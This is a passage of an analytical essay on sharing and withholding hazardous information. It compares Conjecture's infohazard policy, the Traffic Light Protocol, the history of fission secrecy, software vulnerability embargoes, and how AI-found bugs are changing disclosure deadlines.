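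Voting is difficult even if the five researchers don't share the same blind spots. They have to know who the other voters are, and someone who discovers the method later has no reason to accept the result. Only a government can bind that person too, as American law does with information about nuclear weapons.

### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture divided the authority to release a hazard among several people. Its 2022 policy covered only information that could help someone build more powerful AI, and it applied to employees, interns and outside collaborators. Every project was classified as secret, private or public.

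At Conjecture, only people on a written list were allowed to know a secret, although the list could include outsiders. The company kept the list in an access document, along with any details that everyone in the group had agreed to share with others. Everything else about the project was secret. Conjecture admitted that the access document was a small security risk, presumably because anyone who stole it would learn whom to approach.

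Private information was shared with groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and everyone at Redwood Research, another alignment organisation. The exact membership of a group is hard to define, which Conjecture called a necessary evil because nobody had time to record every conversation. Before telling someone new, an employee had to check whether anyone else in that person's group already knew. The employee then explained which groups had access, and told colleagues afterwards. Nobody could put private information in a paper or on a forum. The company advised staff to use this level sparingly, because the secret and public levels were clearer.

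Anyone could ask for a new project to start as a secret. Chief executive Connor Leahy, who was the coordinator, had to agree unless he could justify refusing. Projects that might conceivably make AI more capable were secret by default. One worried person could therefore easily get a new project made secret, but it was much harder to lift the secrecy later.

Any member could propose sharing a secret with someone new. The proposer spoke to the project leader first, then told the other members and gave them a chance to object. If anyone objected, the coordinator made the final decision. If nobody did, he could still veto the newcomer, but he was supposed to do so only if he knew something the others didn't.

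Every project member and the coordinator had to agree before a project could move from secret to private. Every project member also had to agree before private information could be made public, and they had to consult trusted outsiders and persuade a "strong majority" of them.

If Alice had thought of her training method while working at Conjecture, she would have had no special authority as its originator. She could have objected to telling Bob, but Leahy could have overruled her. She could have blocked the move from secret to private, but even an intern who had joined the project a week earlier could have done the same. In principle, Leahy could even have added everyone at the company to the list, one person at a time, over her objections and without formally making the project private. The new members would have had to follow the stricter rules for secrets, but the company's own calculation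 of how likely thirty people are to keep a secret would still have applied to them.

The outside panel looks like the best part of the design. Conjecture said it might ask people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, who had all commented on the policy. Yudkowsky and Christiano have disagreed in public for years about how AI is likely to develop, so they would be less likely than two close colleagues to make the same mistake. The policy didn't define "strong majority", but suppose it meant at least three of the four. If each panelist had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the panel would approve a real hazard about 3% of the time and a harmless idea about 82% of the time.

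The panel has to learn the information to judge it, so four more people know it even if they vote against releasing it. It is also unclear whether the panel ever existed. Conjecture was still approaching people when it published the policy on a forum. The version on its website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), names nobody, though it later refers to the list of trusted sources "above."

### When a stranger has the same idea

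Conjecture also gave its staff practice scenarios. In one, an employee at a coffee gathering for alignment researchers hears someone mention a very good idea related to the employee's secret project. The employee would like to compare notes and may never meet this person again. Conjecture advised the employee to say nothing about the project. Adding someone to a secret takes time, which the company regarded as "a feature and not a bug". But the employee was free to find out how far the other person had got.

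In another case, an employee at a conference hears someone talking openly about an idea very similar to a secret project and wonders whether to warn them. The advice was to do so only if the employee was confident of not giving anything away in the conversation, and otherwise to go to the project leader and the coordinator.

The stranger has no obligation to Conjecture and can publish at any time. If the employee says nothing, the stranger may unknowingly spread a hazard. A warning would reveal that a company working on AI takes the idea seriously, which may be the best evidence yet that it works. The employee could give a more general warning, for example that anyone with an idea for cheaper training should ask a few careful people before posting it. That would reveal less, but the stranger may well ignore it.

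The advice to find out more at the coffee gathering is less attractive. The stranger speaks freely because they think this is an ordinary conversation about research, while the Conjecture employee is checking how close a rival has come. This is useful to Conjecture, since a secret that others are about to find may not be worth keeping. But if people expect this treatment, they will be more reluctant to talk to its staff. The policy partly guards against that, because employees were supposed to admit, if asked directly, that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why.

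Conjecture also told employees who realised they had just let something dangerous slip to speak to the project leader and coordinator before asking the listeners to keep quiet. It offered no general rule beyond that. A listener may have taken the remark for small talk, and an anxious request for secrecy would show them that it was important.

### Objections to the policy

The comments under Conjecture's post were mostly friendly, but one reader thought the procedure would be too slow. This reader opposed consensus decisions in any organisation that has to move quickly, and preferred to let one person decide, perhaps with a rule that some number of others could jointly block the decision. The reader also warned that outsiders who seem likely to answer within days often take months, and suggested getting them to promise an answer within a month.

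The coordinator could cause delays too. The reader imagined a team asking why its project had finished two months late, and learning that nobody had been able to get hold of him to approve new collaborators. The reader proposed time limits:

| Request | Time to answer |
|---|---|
| May I share this private project with a particular person? | The same day, ideally within three hours |
| May I add someone to a secret project? | Two days |
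| May we change the level of secrecy? | Five working days |

If the answer to the last request wasn't no, the change should be under way within two weeks of the request.

A secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. Another commenter noticed this and called it a "minor bug", but it looks more serious than that. Suppose a secret turns out to be harmless, and each person who knows it has a 90% chance of agreeing to release it, independently of the others. Three people will all agree 73% of the time, ten people 35% of the time, and thirty people only 4% of the time. Conjecture calculated the same 4% chance that thirty people would all keep a secret. So a secret is more likely to get out by accident when more people know it, even though permission to release it is harder to get.

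The first reader's idea of requiring several people to agree before blocking a release would largely solve this. If blocking a release took six of the thirty, they would wrongly block the harmless secret about 7% of the time. If the secret were dangerous, and each of them had a 90% chance of recognizing the danger, they would almost certainly block it.

In the company's defence, a delay usually does less harm than a disclosure that nobody can reverse. But the people who wrote the policy also wrote that 99% of ideas are "brain food", whose whole value comes from sharing them. If most ideas are like that and many of them start out as secrets, a slow release procedure will mostly delay ideas that should be shared.

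One reader's more basic complaint was that the policy set out who decides and in what order but, apart from five examples of presumed hazards, gave them little help judging whether an idea is dangerous. Two organisations could follow the policy exactly and make opposite decisions about the same method.

### When the person in charge has gone

Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of superintelligent AI. The policy had no provision for the company closing. Former staff may still know things they agreed to keep secret, and under the old rules they would need every member of a project to agree before sharing them.

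Even the line of succession is unclear. The forum version named four people in order, starting with Leahy. The version on Conjecture's website listed job titles in one place, from chief executive down to research leads, and the original four names in another. Job titles work better while a company is running, because someone always holds the job, but names work better once it closes, because the jobs no longer exist and the people can still be reached.

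Bob has the same problem on a smaller scale if Alice dies or stops answering her messages. If she owned the method, her rights might pass to her heirs, but they may know nothing about AI. Bob is keeping the method secret out of caution, so the decision to release it should pass to someone who can judge the danger. Ideally, Alice chooses that person when she tells Bob. If she didn't, he should look for someone who already knows the method and whose judgment she trusted. He shouldn't treat her silence as consent, but he also shouldn't have to keep a harmless idea secret forever because he can't reach her.

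Other AI organisations have made less of their rules public. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, announced that it would leave most of its new research unpublished by default. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says it weighs the safety benefit of each publication against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviews difficult cases. Both policies are about an organisation's own discoveries, so they don't cover Bob, who doesn't work for Alice and heard about her method in conversation.

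### Labels that stay with the information

People who defend computer networks often receive sensitive information from other organisations, such as details of an attack in progress. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. The current version, 2.0, dates from 2022. The person who shares the information chooses the label.

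| Label | Whom a recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| Red | Nobody |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| Amber | Those people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's professional community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share a hazard more widely than its label allows has to get permission from the original source. This covers a case that Ruthenis's rule does not, in which Bob tells Carol about Alice's method. Under the protocol, Bob would have to pass on Alice's label with the method, and Carol would have to ask Alice before publishing it.

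The labels are also much quicker to use than Conjecture's procedure. Alice can say "amber" as she starts to speak, without an access document or a vote, and Bob will understand that he may tell colleagues who need to know. If she thinks a wider audience would be safe, she can change the label herself.

The drawback is that Alice alone decides. She can mark a trivial idea red, and Bob can't appeal. In security work, the source often knows most about the damage a leak would do, because the attack is on its own network. Alice knows her method best, but she has no such advantage in judging what others would do with it. The protocol also relies on trust and has no procedure for a source who has vanished. Researchers who report software flaws often deal with this by setting a deadline, after which the source loses control.

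### How the news of fission spread

The discovery of nuclear fission is a case where information was passed on without the condition under which it had been shared. In December 1938 the chemist Otto Hahn wrote from Berlin to Lise Meitner, a former colleague who had fled to Sweden, about a puzzling result with uranium. She and her nephew, Otto Frisch, realised that the nucleus had split. In early January Frisch told Niels Bohr, who was about to sail to America. Bohr promised to keep quiet until Frisch and Meitner had published their paper.

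On the ship, Bohr discussed the discovery with a colleague, Léon Rosenfeld, but forgot to mention the promise. Rosenfeld told the physicists at Princeton on the day they landed, and within days the news had reached other laboratories. Rosenfeld had broken no promise and had no reason to think the subject was confidential.

Frisch had asked Bohr to wait so that he and Meitner would get the credit. This was a matter of ownership, so the mistake was fairly easy to repair. Bohr was horrified and worked hard to make sure that everyone knew whose idea it was. If Frisch had asked for silence because he feared a bomb, Bohr could not have repaired the mistake. Even perfect silence from Bohr wouldn't have achieved much, because Frisch could set terms only for the people he told, and Hahn, who had started the chain, had already published his results in Germany.

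A few weeks later, Szilard began campaigning for secrecy out of caution. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who was likely to be doing the same experiments, and raised the possibility of an agreement not to publish. Joliot's group could find out for itself anything Szilard had told him, so Szilard couldn't give or refuse permission and could only try to persuade him.

Joliot's group published in March. When Szilard's allies cabled to ask them to hold back further results, they replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. Joliot's group published again in April. The Americans, who had been holding back their own papers, then released them too, because waiting would have lost them the credit and would no longer have kept anything secret.

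This makes agreements between rival discoverers fragile. If three groups each have an 80% chance of joining and keeping their word, all three do so only 51% of the time, and one refusal can lead the others to back out. That risk also gives each group a reason to doubt the agreement before it starts.

A different arrangement worked better in 1940. The physicist Gregory Breit helped set up a committee under the US National Research Council, and journal editors sent it papers on fission before printing them. If the committee advised against publication, the author could agree to wait, and the journal could later print the paper with the date it had arrived. Authors could therefore keep their claim to a discovery while others judged the danger. Breit also needed the cooperation of only a few editors, whereas Szilard had tried to persuade every laboratory. But the committee had no power over journals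 abroad, and it helped that Europe was by then at war.

Szilard also largely drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Szilard wanted the American government to act before Germany did, and the United States eventually built the bomb. A government can impose secrecy on people who would not have agreed to it, but it may also be the organisation best able to use the information it receives. If Alice is afraid that someone will use her method to train a dangerous system, she has to ask whether the officials she reports it to might want such a system.

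### The sequence that one team held

In the botulinum case of 2013, the originators, researchers at the California Department of Public Health, kept control of the genetic sequence. They consulted several federal agencies, and the editors of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to print the papers without it. The plan was to release the sequence once a treatment existed.

It was sensible to name an event that would end the secrecy, because nobody had to guess how long it would last or wait for the originators to change their minds. But the secrecy also hindered work on the treatment that was supposed to end it.

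The team also controlled the evidence for its own warning, so outsiders couldn't easily find its mistake about the antitoxins. The researchers acted in good faith and asked for advice, but their advisers could judge only the team's results. A panel that reads Alice's description of her method would be in the same position. Alice could instead let Grace, who has no stake in the answer, run the method and measure how much it really saves before anyone decides whether Bob must keep it secret.

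## Software flaws under embargo: the same rules with deadlines and data

People who defend computers have to share dangerous information every day. Someone who finds a flaw that would let an attacker break into other people's machines has to tell the people who can repair it, and they have to keep it secret while they work. Written rules for this go back to at least 2000. They set a date for the secrecy to end before anyone else learns of the flaw, so there is mostly no need to ask how long each person would have taken to find it alone.

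### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher named Hana finds a flaw in a free library that thousands of programs use to display images. She writes privately to its maintainers, whom security researchers call the vendor even if they sell nothing.

If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many products, Hana can ask a coordinator for help. One of the oldest is CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports between finders and vendors. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the staff check the report, decide whether to take it on and try to reach the vendor. They plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt to reach it, or on another date they agree with Hana.

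The vendor writes a repair, called a patch. But most people get the library from another organisation, either inside a company's product or as part of a Linux distribution, which is a complete operating system assembled from free software. If the vendor released the patch without warning these organisations, attackers could study it to find the flaw and attack everyone who hadn't updated. So Hana or the vendor first tells these organisations about the flaw under an embargo, an agreement to keep the information within a named group until a set date. On that date they all release the patch and Hana publishes an explanation, but users remain exposed until they install the patch.

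Hana is the originator, and everyone else knows about the flaw secondhand. Alice wants silence and Bob wants to speak, but a vendor may be happy for the silence to last forever, since repairs cost money and flaws are embarrassing. CERT/CC argues in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that without responsible disclosure, people who find flaws often feel they have to publish them to force vendors to act. So a deadline sets both how long the vendor has to make the repair and how long everyone should keep quiet.

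### The current terms

| | Normal limit | If attackers are using the flaw | If someone else publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | A separate, shorter deadline | The team may publish its own details |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner | No separate rule |
| linux-distros | 14 days | No separate rule | Members may speak once publication is substantially complete |

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. Under its *90+30 policy*, which applied until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor met the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing details, so that users had time to install it. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team has dropped the extra 30 days and now publishes 90 days after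 reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Under the old policy, if a vendor released a patch on day 47, the details appeared on day 77. With a 30-day deadline, they will appear on day 30, 17 days before the patch.

CERT/CC also publishes whether or not there is a patch. It announced its 45-day limit in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000) and has kept it since. It may publish sooner if the threat is especially serious, or later if the flaw requires changes to a technical standard. Before publication, it generally tells anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, including vendors whose products may turn out to be safe.

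The linux-distros list is a private mailing list for the security staff of Linux distributions. Its rules, in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, are the closest of the three to Ruthenis's. Members may share what they receive, or even hint at it, only with people on their own team who need it. This restriction lasts until the agreed date, unless the reporter lifts it or others publish the flaw first. The policy requires "substantially complete publication by others", so a rumour or partial explanation isn't enough.

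Ruthenis's rule leaves Bob free to use Alice's method himself, but members of the list may use the information only to fix the flaw and, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential systems. A member who wants to tell a colleague, as Bob might want to tell Carol, must first get the colleague to agree to the same terms. In the Traffic Light Protocol, this would be "amber" without the permission to tell clients or the rest of the organisation.

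A member who leaks a flaw by mistake must also urgently tell the reporter and the list, investigate how far the information went, and explain how their team will prevent another leak. Telling the list lets the other members release their patches early. If Bob accidentally reveals Alice's method, she can do much less about it, but she may still want to know.

The list has no exception for a member who would have found the flaw without help. An exception would make little difference, since the longest permitted wait is two weeks. Openwall's statistics include three embargoes from early 2026 that lasted 11.7, 13.7 and 14.2 days, the last slightly over the limit. The restrictions cover only what members receive through the list, so someone who had already found the flaw presumably keeps whatever freedom they had before.

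### What a date replaces

Suppose Hana tells twenty people about the flaw. Under the graded rule, each would have to estimate when they would have known about it anyway, and the earliest estimate would in effect free everyone to share it. With a deadline, all twenty have the same date, and they knew before opening her message how long the wait could be. Hindsight bias can't shorten the wait, because no one has to imagine what they would have discovered.

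The drawback of a single deadline is that it can't suit every flaw. A maintainer can sometimes fix a small mistake in an afternoon, while a flaw in a processor's design may take many months. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023), who founded the list, admitted that 14 days might not be enough for processor flaws and said it was lucky that the list had received almost none of them.

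Most policies therefore allow some extensions, but people who find many flaws try to grant few. Google Project Zero (2019) reported, in an answer it has since updated, that it had extended a deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Help Net Security quotes its complaint that rules requiring negotiation with vendors "are quickly becoming unmanageable". Alice and Bob have time for a long conversation about one method, but they couldn't have one several times a week.

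The linux-distros policy does use an estimate of independent discovery in one case. Some reporters send the list a working attack program along with their description of a flaw. They have to publish the description when the embargo ends, but may hold back the program. The policy encourages them to release it within 30 days, and the delay may match their estimate of how long others would need to write one. This resembles the graded rule, but the estimate is of when outsiders, rather than the recipient, would have the dangerous thing.

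Security researchers also disagree about whether worse flaws need different deadlines. Project Zero sets the same deadline for all flaws. Its reason, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, is that severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that attackers will find the flaw. If a flaw is ten times as bad, a day of delay does ten times as much harm when attackers already know about it, but publishing a day too soon also does ten times as much harm when they don't. The two effects cancel, so the best date stays the same.

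But maintainers have limited time, and a shorter deadline for serious flaws gives them a reason to fix those first. The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that a harsh uniform deadline would instead make them rush to fix the flaws that the team reported while more severe flaws reported by others waited.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

An embargo protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime. A 2017 study by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris tried to measure how often flaws are found more than once by looking for duplicate reports in records of more than 4,300 flaws. According to Mayersen's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero*, the study found that 15% to 20% of flaws were discovered independently at least twice within a year. For Android, Google's phone software, the figure was 14% within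 60 days and 20% within 90. For the Chrome browser, it was 13% within 60 days.

At a steady pace, a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% a year would mean 4% to 5% in 90 days. The Android figure is about four times that. Either people find Android flaws unusually often, or second discoveries tend to come soon after the first. Both are plausible, since researchers often look at the same new feature at the same time.

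People usually cite a study by RAND, an American research institute, also from 2017, for a rate of about 5.7% a year. The studies counted different things. Herr and colleagues used reports on popular software, where many people were looking for flaws and had reasons to report them. RAND took flaws that a private group had kept secret for its own use and counted how many later became public. People who keep flaws for years may choose ones that are hard to find. If another group found one of those flaws and also kept it secret, the study would have missed it.

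Attackers who find a flaw don't usually report it, so both figures probably miss some discoveries. A second report also may not be independent, because the second person may have had a hint. Both studies are also out of date, because they describe people who searched without today's AI tools.

The chance that an attacker will rediscover an unpatched flaw is, by itself, a weak reason to publish it. Suppose that a vendor hasn't patched a flaw by day 30 but will do so on day 90, and that an attacker has a 5% chance of finding it independently by then. If Hana publishes on day 30, there is a 95% chance that she gives attackers something they wouldn't otherwise have had before the patch. Even if the chance of rediscovery were 50%, she would do so half the time. The case for publishing is much stronger if the threat of publication makes vendors work faster, or if users who know about the flaw can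 protect themselves without a patch.

Project Zero says its deadlines make vendors faster. By July 2019 it had published 1,585 flaws that vendors had fixed (96%) and 66 that they hadn't. It saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years and another double the frequency of its regular updates. The team has no comparable group of vendors without a deadline, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. But vendors fixed 1,411 of the flaws within 90 days and the other 174 within a two-week grace period, so the deadline probably influenced them.

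### When everyone has the same tool

In 2026 maintainers began to describe much more frequent rediscovery. In *Significant raise of reports*, Willy Tarreau (2026) wrote that the security list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day the list also received reports of the same bug from different people, which he said had never happened before. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel developer, saw duplicates arrive within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

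Bagnall (2026) estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. As far as he could tell, each invalid report was wrong in a different way. This suggests that the duplicates come from real flaws that several tools can find, rather than one tool repeating the same mistake. Google reports in *Expanding Transparency* that its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws, now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Google doesn't say how much the total number of reports has grown, so the proportion of duplicates may have risen by much less.

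Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". New kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says such bugs surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* reports that the documentation now tells people to publicly report bugs found with AI. One participant in the discussion that Bagnall joined had proposed treating every flaw found by a language model as "already publicly known".

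If that is right, an embargo on such a flaw protects little. A later message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) points out that the next person to run the tool will either send the maintainers a duplicate report or, if malicious, attack while the maintainers are still keeping the flaw secret.

Bagnall had argued that repairs should still be coordinated, even if disclosure isn't, because AI also makes it easier to work out an attack from a patch. If one distribution releases its patch on Monday and another on Friday, the second distribution's users are in more danger between those days than they used to be. He thinks it matters how people install updates. A web browser can often update automatically, while engineers may spend months planning the upgrade of a large computing system.

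The evidence that attackers find the same flaws is thinner. Duplicate reports come from people who report flaws, many of whom scan the same famous programs because they want credit or a reward. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* gives figures from Google on actual attacks. Monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August 2026, to 10,740. Attacks on flaws that had no patch yet rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to eleven. Observed attacks involved only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Some attacks go unnoticed, and skilled attackers have good reason to hide theirs, but these figures don't show attacks rising as fast as discoveries.

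Even so, several organisations have shortened their embargoes.

| | Earlier limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| GNOME | 90 days | 30 days, since 1 August 2026 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, from 1 January 2027 |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a patch | 90 days, then 60 in 2027 and 30 in 2028 |

GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, had another reason to shorten its disclosure deadline besides the growing number of reports. Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days* reports that maintainers usually fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or missed the deadline altogether. The last two months of secrecy therefore led to few repairs. They may still have kept some attackers from learning about the flaws, so the change makes sense if those attackers would soon have found the flaws anyway or if the earlier deadline gets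 neglected ones repaired. Coopersmith (2026) shared the news on a public security list in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*. A later message from Coopersmith quotes the developer Sebastian Pipping, who hoped other projects wouldn't copy the change.

Other critics fear that the people fixing the flaws can't keep up. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". A company can respond to a shorter deadline by hiring more engineers, but a volunteer who already spends every evening on the program has little more time to give.

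The new tools also make it possible to test whether someone would have found the information without being told, which Alice and Bob could only argue about. Suppose Hana tells a maintainer about a flaw, and he says his own AI tool would have found it the following week. He can check by running the tool on the code with the instructions he was already using. If it reports the flaw, he has much better evidence than a feeling that the flaw was obvious. The test isn't valid if he points the tool at the right file or changes its instructions, because Hana's report would then have steered the search. This works for flaws because anyone can search the same code again in a few hours, whereas Bob can't repeat a year of research as if he had never heard Alice's remark.

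### Flaws that AI companies' models find

Anthropic's models find so many flaws that the company has had to write rules for itself as a finder. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched (Anthropic, 2026). At the old rate of 20% a year, spread evenly, other people would find about 220 of the remaining 4,458 within 90 days. If other people now find a third of flaws within a month, which is only a guess based on Bagnall's estimate, they would find about 3,100 in the same 90 days.

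Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the new deadlines end early if a patch appears. A vendor that is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are using the flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer hasn't answered after 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch exists before publishing full technical details, but may publish them sooner if they are already public.

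Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's opinion when they disagree about how serious a flaw is, unless it has credible evidence of attacks. In Ruthenis's terms, the teller defers to the recipient. This is sensible here because the maintainer usually knows better how people use the program, though a maintainer who wants more time also has a reason to call the flaw minor.

The old 90-day rule was hard to keep. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the deadline. Anthropic had found thousands of flaws faster than maintainers could repair them, so keeping to the deadline would have meant publishing many at once. A deadline puts less pressure on maintainers when the finder can't enforce it without hurting users.

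OpenAI takes the opposite approach and leaves its disclosure timelines open-ended by default, according to its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws in other people's software, including ones found by its AI agents. An open-ended timeline can suit a flaw that is hard to repair, but it gives a reluctant vendor less reason to hurry. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, took part in Project Zero's 2025 trial of announcing early that a flaw exists.

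Anthropic's terms for Project Glasswing raise a question about who counts as the finder of a flaw. In this programme, selected organisations use Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, to look for flaws. At first they had to keep their findings inside the programme. These terms were stricter than the deference rule. Nobody had told the partners about the flaws, but they still needed permission to discuss them because Anthropic had supplied the tool. In May 2026, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic let them share findings at their own discretion with regulators, maintainers or the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing.

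Anthropic also uses hash commitments, the method Bob could use to show what he knew before Alice spoke. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries in early November, each a string of characters computed from the details of a finding. Before the maintainer hears about a flaw, readers see only the string and a date. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so the company can't commit to many guesses and quietly remove the wrong ones. But the date comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the entry appeared. An outsider who wants proof should rely on the day someone else first saw the string.

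### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017 Project Zero reported a group of processor design flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that could let one program read another's data. Chip makers couldn't replace every processor, so the makers of operating systems and browsers had to change their software to protect people. Project Zero extended its deadline, and 216 days passed between the report and publication.

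Linux developers write their code in public, and late in 2017 outsiders noticed a large and unusually hurried change to the part of Linux that separates programs from the core of the system. The change would slow some computers down, which developers don't normally accept without a good reason. Journalists and researchers outside the embargo began to work out the reason, helped by public remarks from people who knew it. The companies had planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but by 3 January outsiders had pieced together so much that the companies published early.

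These outsiders had made no promises and been told nothing in confidence, so under Ruthenis's rule they were free to talk. The people under embargo could have avoided careless remarks, but they couldn't hide the repair while developing it in public. A longer embargo allows more time to prepare, but it also makes outsiders more likely to notice the preparations. If Bob starts work on a defence against Alice's method, a colleague who sees the defence may learn something about the method.

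### Bellovin's DNS attack

Around 1990 the computer scientist Steven Bellovin discovered an attack on the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. He decided not to publish after talking to various people, as he recounted in *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011). He gave his paper to trusted colleagues and to CERT, and assumes that some of them passed it on.

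Eventually someone used the attack, and Bellovin published. He never learned whether one of the readers had shared it carelessly, someone had stolen it, or the attackers had found it on their own. He concluded that his silence had mainly delayed the development of defences, and that he was "wrong to have held back the paper".

He was well placed to judge, but he was judging in hindsight, knowing that the attack had appeared. If he had published in 1990, attackers would have had it then, and defenders might not have been ready first. His delay may have prevented attacks for several years. His regret is persuasive because people seem to have done so little in that time. He had given the paper to people he trusted to keep it confidential, but he set no deadline for producing a defence. Hana also tells a few people in confidence, but she tells those who can write the patch and gives them a deadline.

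### Most hazards have no patch

Software embargoes end because the danger falls once people install the patch. Some people never install it, so the information stays useful to attackers for years, but attackers have fewer targets after each update. Alice's method for cheaper training has no vendor to release a patch. If Bob publishes it after 90 days, a careless company can use it as easily as on the first day. A deadline helps Alice only if someone uses the time to make the method less dangerous.

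Nobody can patch the human body like software, but some scientific results do help people defend themselves. In 2011 a US government agency asked researchers to withhold details of an experiment that let a strain of bird flu spread between ferrets. Public health officials needed those details to know which mutations to watch for in the wild. Ron Fouchier, one of the scientists, said in an interview quoted by Bellovin that the list of people to inform came to more than 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts. He doubted that information shared with more than ten people could stay secret. His argument is stronger for flu than for a weapon design, because a weapon design would give most of those experts nothing to watch for.

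Software researchers can also safely say more about what they are withholding than researchers in some other fields can. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it named the vendor and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but kept the technical details back. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, argued that this wouldn't materially help attackers, since everyone expects complex software to have flaws. Physicists in 1940 didn't have this protection, because the existence of secret research was itself informative. Bellovin describes how the Soviet scientist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the Americans and British were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Similarly, a rival who hears that there is a much cheaper way to train AI systems learns that it is worth looking for one.

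Alice could still borrow part of Hana's procedure. Before telling Bob, she could ask what work would make the method safer to discuss, such as developing a way for outsiders to detect when a company is using it. She could then share the method with the people able to do that work, under the linux-distros terms, and agree with them on a date to review progress. They would have a reason to end the embargo if the work succeeded, but not just because the date had arrived.

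## When silence does harm: false alarms, manipulation and the duty to warn

Alice could have asked Bob to accept terms like those of the linux-distros list before she described her method. She asked for no commitment, so it is unclear what she can hold him to. Other recipients promise secrecy before they hear the information, then learn something they would never have agreed to hide.

### What Bob owes without a promise

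In *Four Arguments for Confidentiality*, Lee summarises the philosopher Sissela Bok's reasons for keeping confidences. People need control over personal information. Relationships are valuable, and people in them have to be able to share secrets. Anyone who pledges silence gives up some freedom to act. Finally, society benefits when people can confide in professionals such as doctors.

Alice's method isn't personal information, and Bob made no promise. He may owe her something as a friend. The last reason, usefulness, fits him best even though he isn't her doctor, because Ruthenis also argues that researchers will talk more freely if they can count on each other's silence.

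But a duty that rests on usefulness, unlike a promise, can be challenged by pointing to its bad consequences. *Confidentiality and its limits*, a textbook chapter on professional ethics, warns that an appeal to good consequences "can backfire once we tally the negative outcomes". If Bob's silence does more harm than good, even after he counts the damage that speaking would do to future confidences, he loses the main reason for it. Bok (1983), in *The Limits of Confidentiality*, observes that a duty of secrecy helps reinforce a profession's claim to professional status. Researchers who say they guard dangerous knowledge may gain status in a similar way, so someone should check how dangerous that knowledge is.

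Staying silent is also a burden for Bob, which Alice imposed on him without asking. If a colleague asks whether he knows a cheaper way to train AI systems, he may have to lie, or give something away by refusing to answer. One person who writes about secrecy now often starts a sensitive conversation with 5 to 25 minutes on what each side may repeat, and regularly turns down information that comes with strict conditions. Bob could have turned down the secret too, but only if Alice had warned him before sharing it.

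Someone who promises secrecy in advance doesn't know exactly what they're agreeing to hide. Suppose Alice asks Bob to keep a research idea quiet, he agrees, and she then tells him that her company's system has been giving users dangerous medical advice. It's a stretch to say that he agreed to hide injuries. But if promises made in advance never counted, nobody could get one for a real hazard, because describing it fully would reveal it. Alice can avoid this problem by first describing the secret in general terms. She might say that it concerns the cost of training, that nobody is using it as far as she knows, and that she wants silence for about a year. If she knows that any of this is false, Bob never agreed to keep the secret she actually told him.

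### Promises and good-faith efforts

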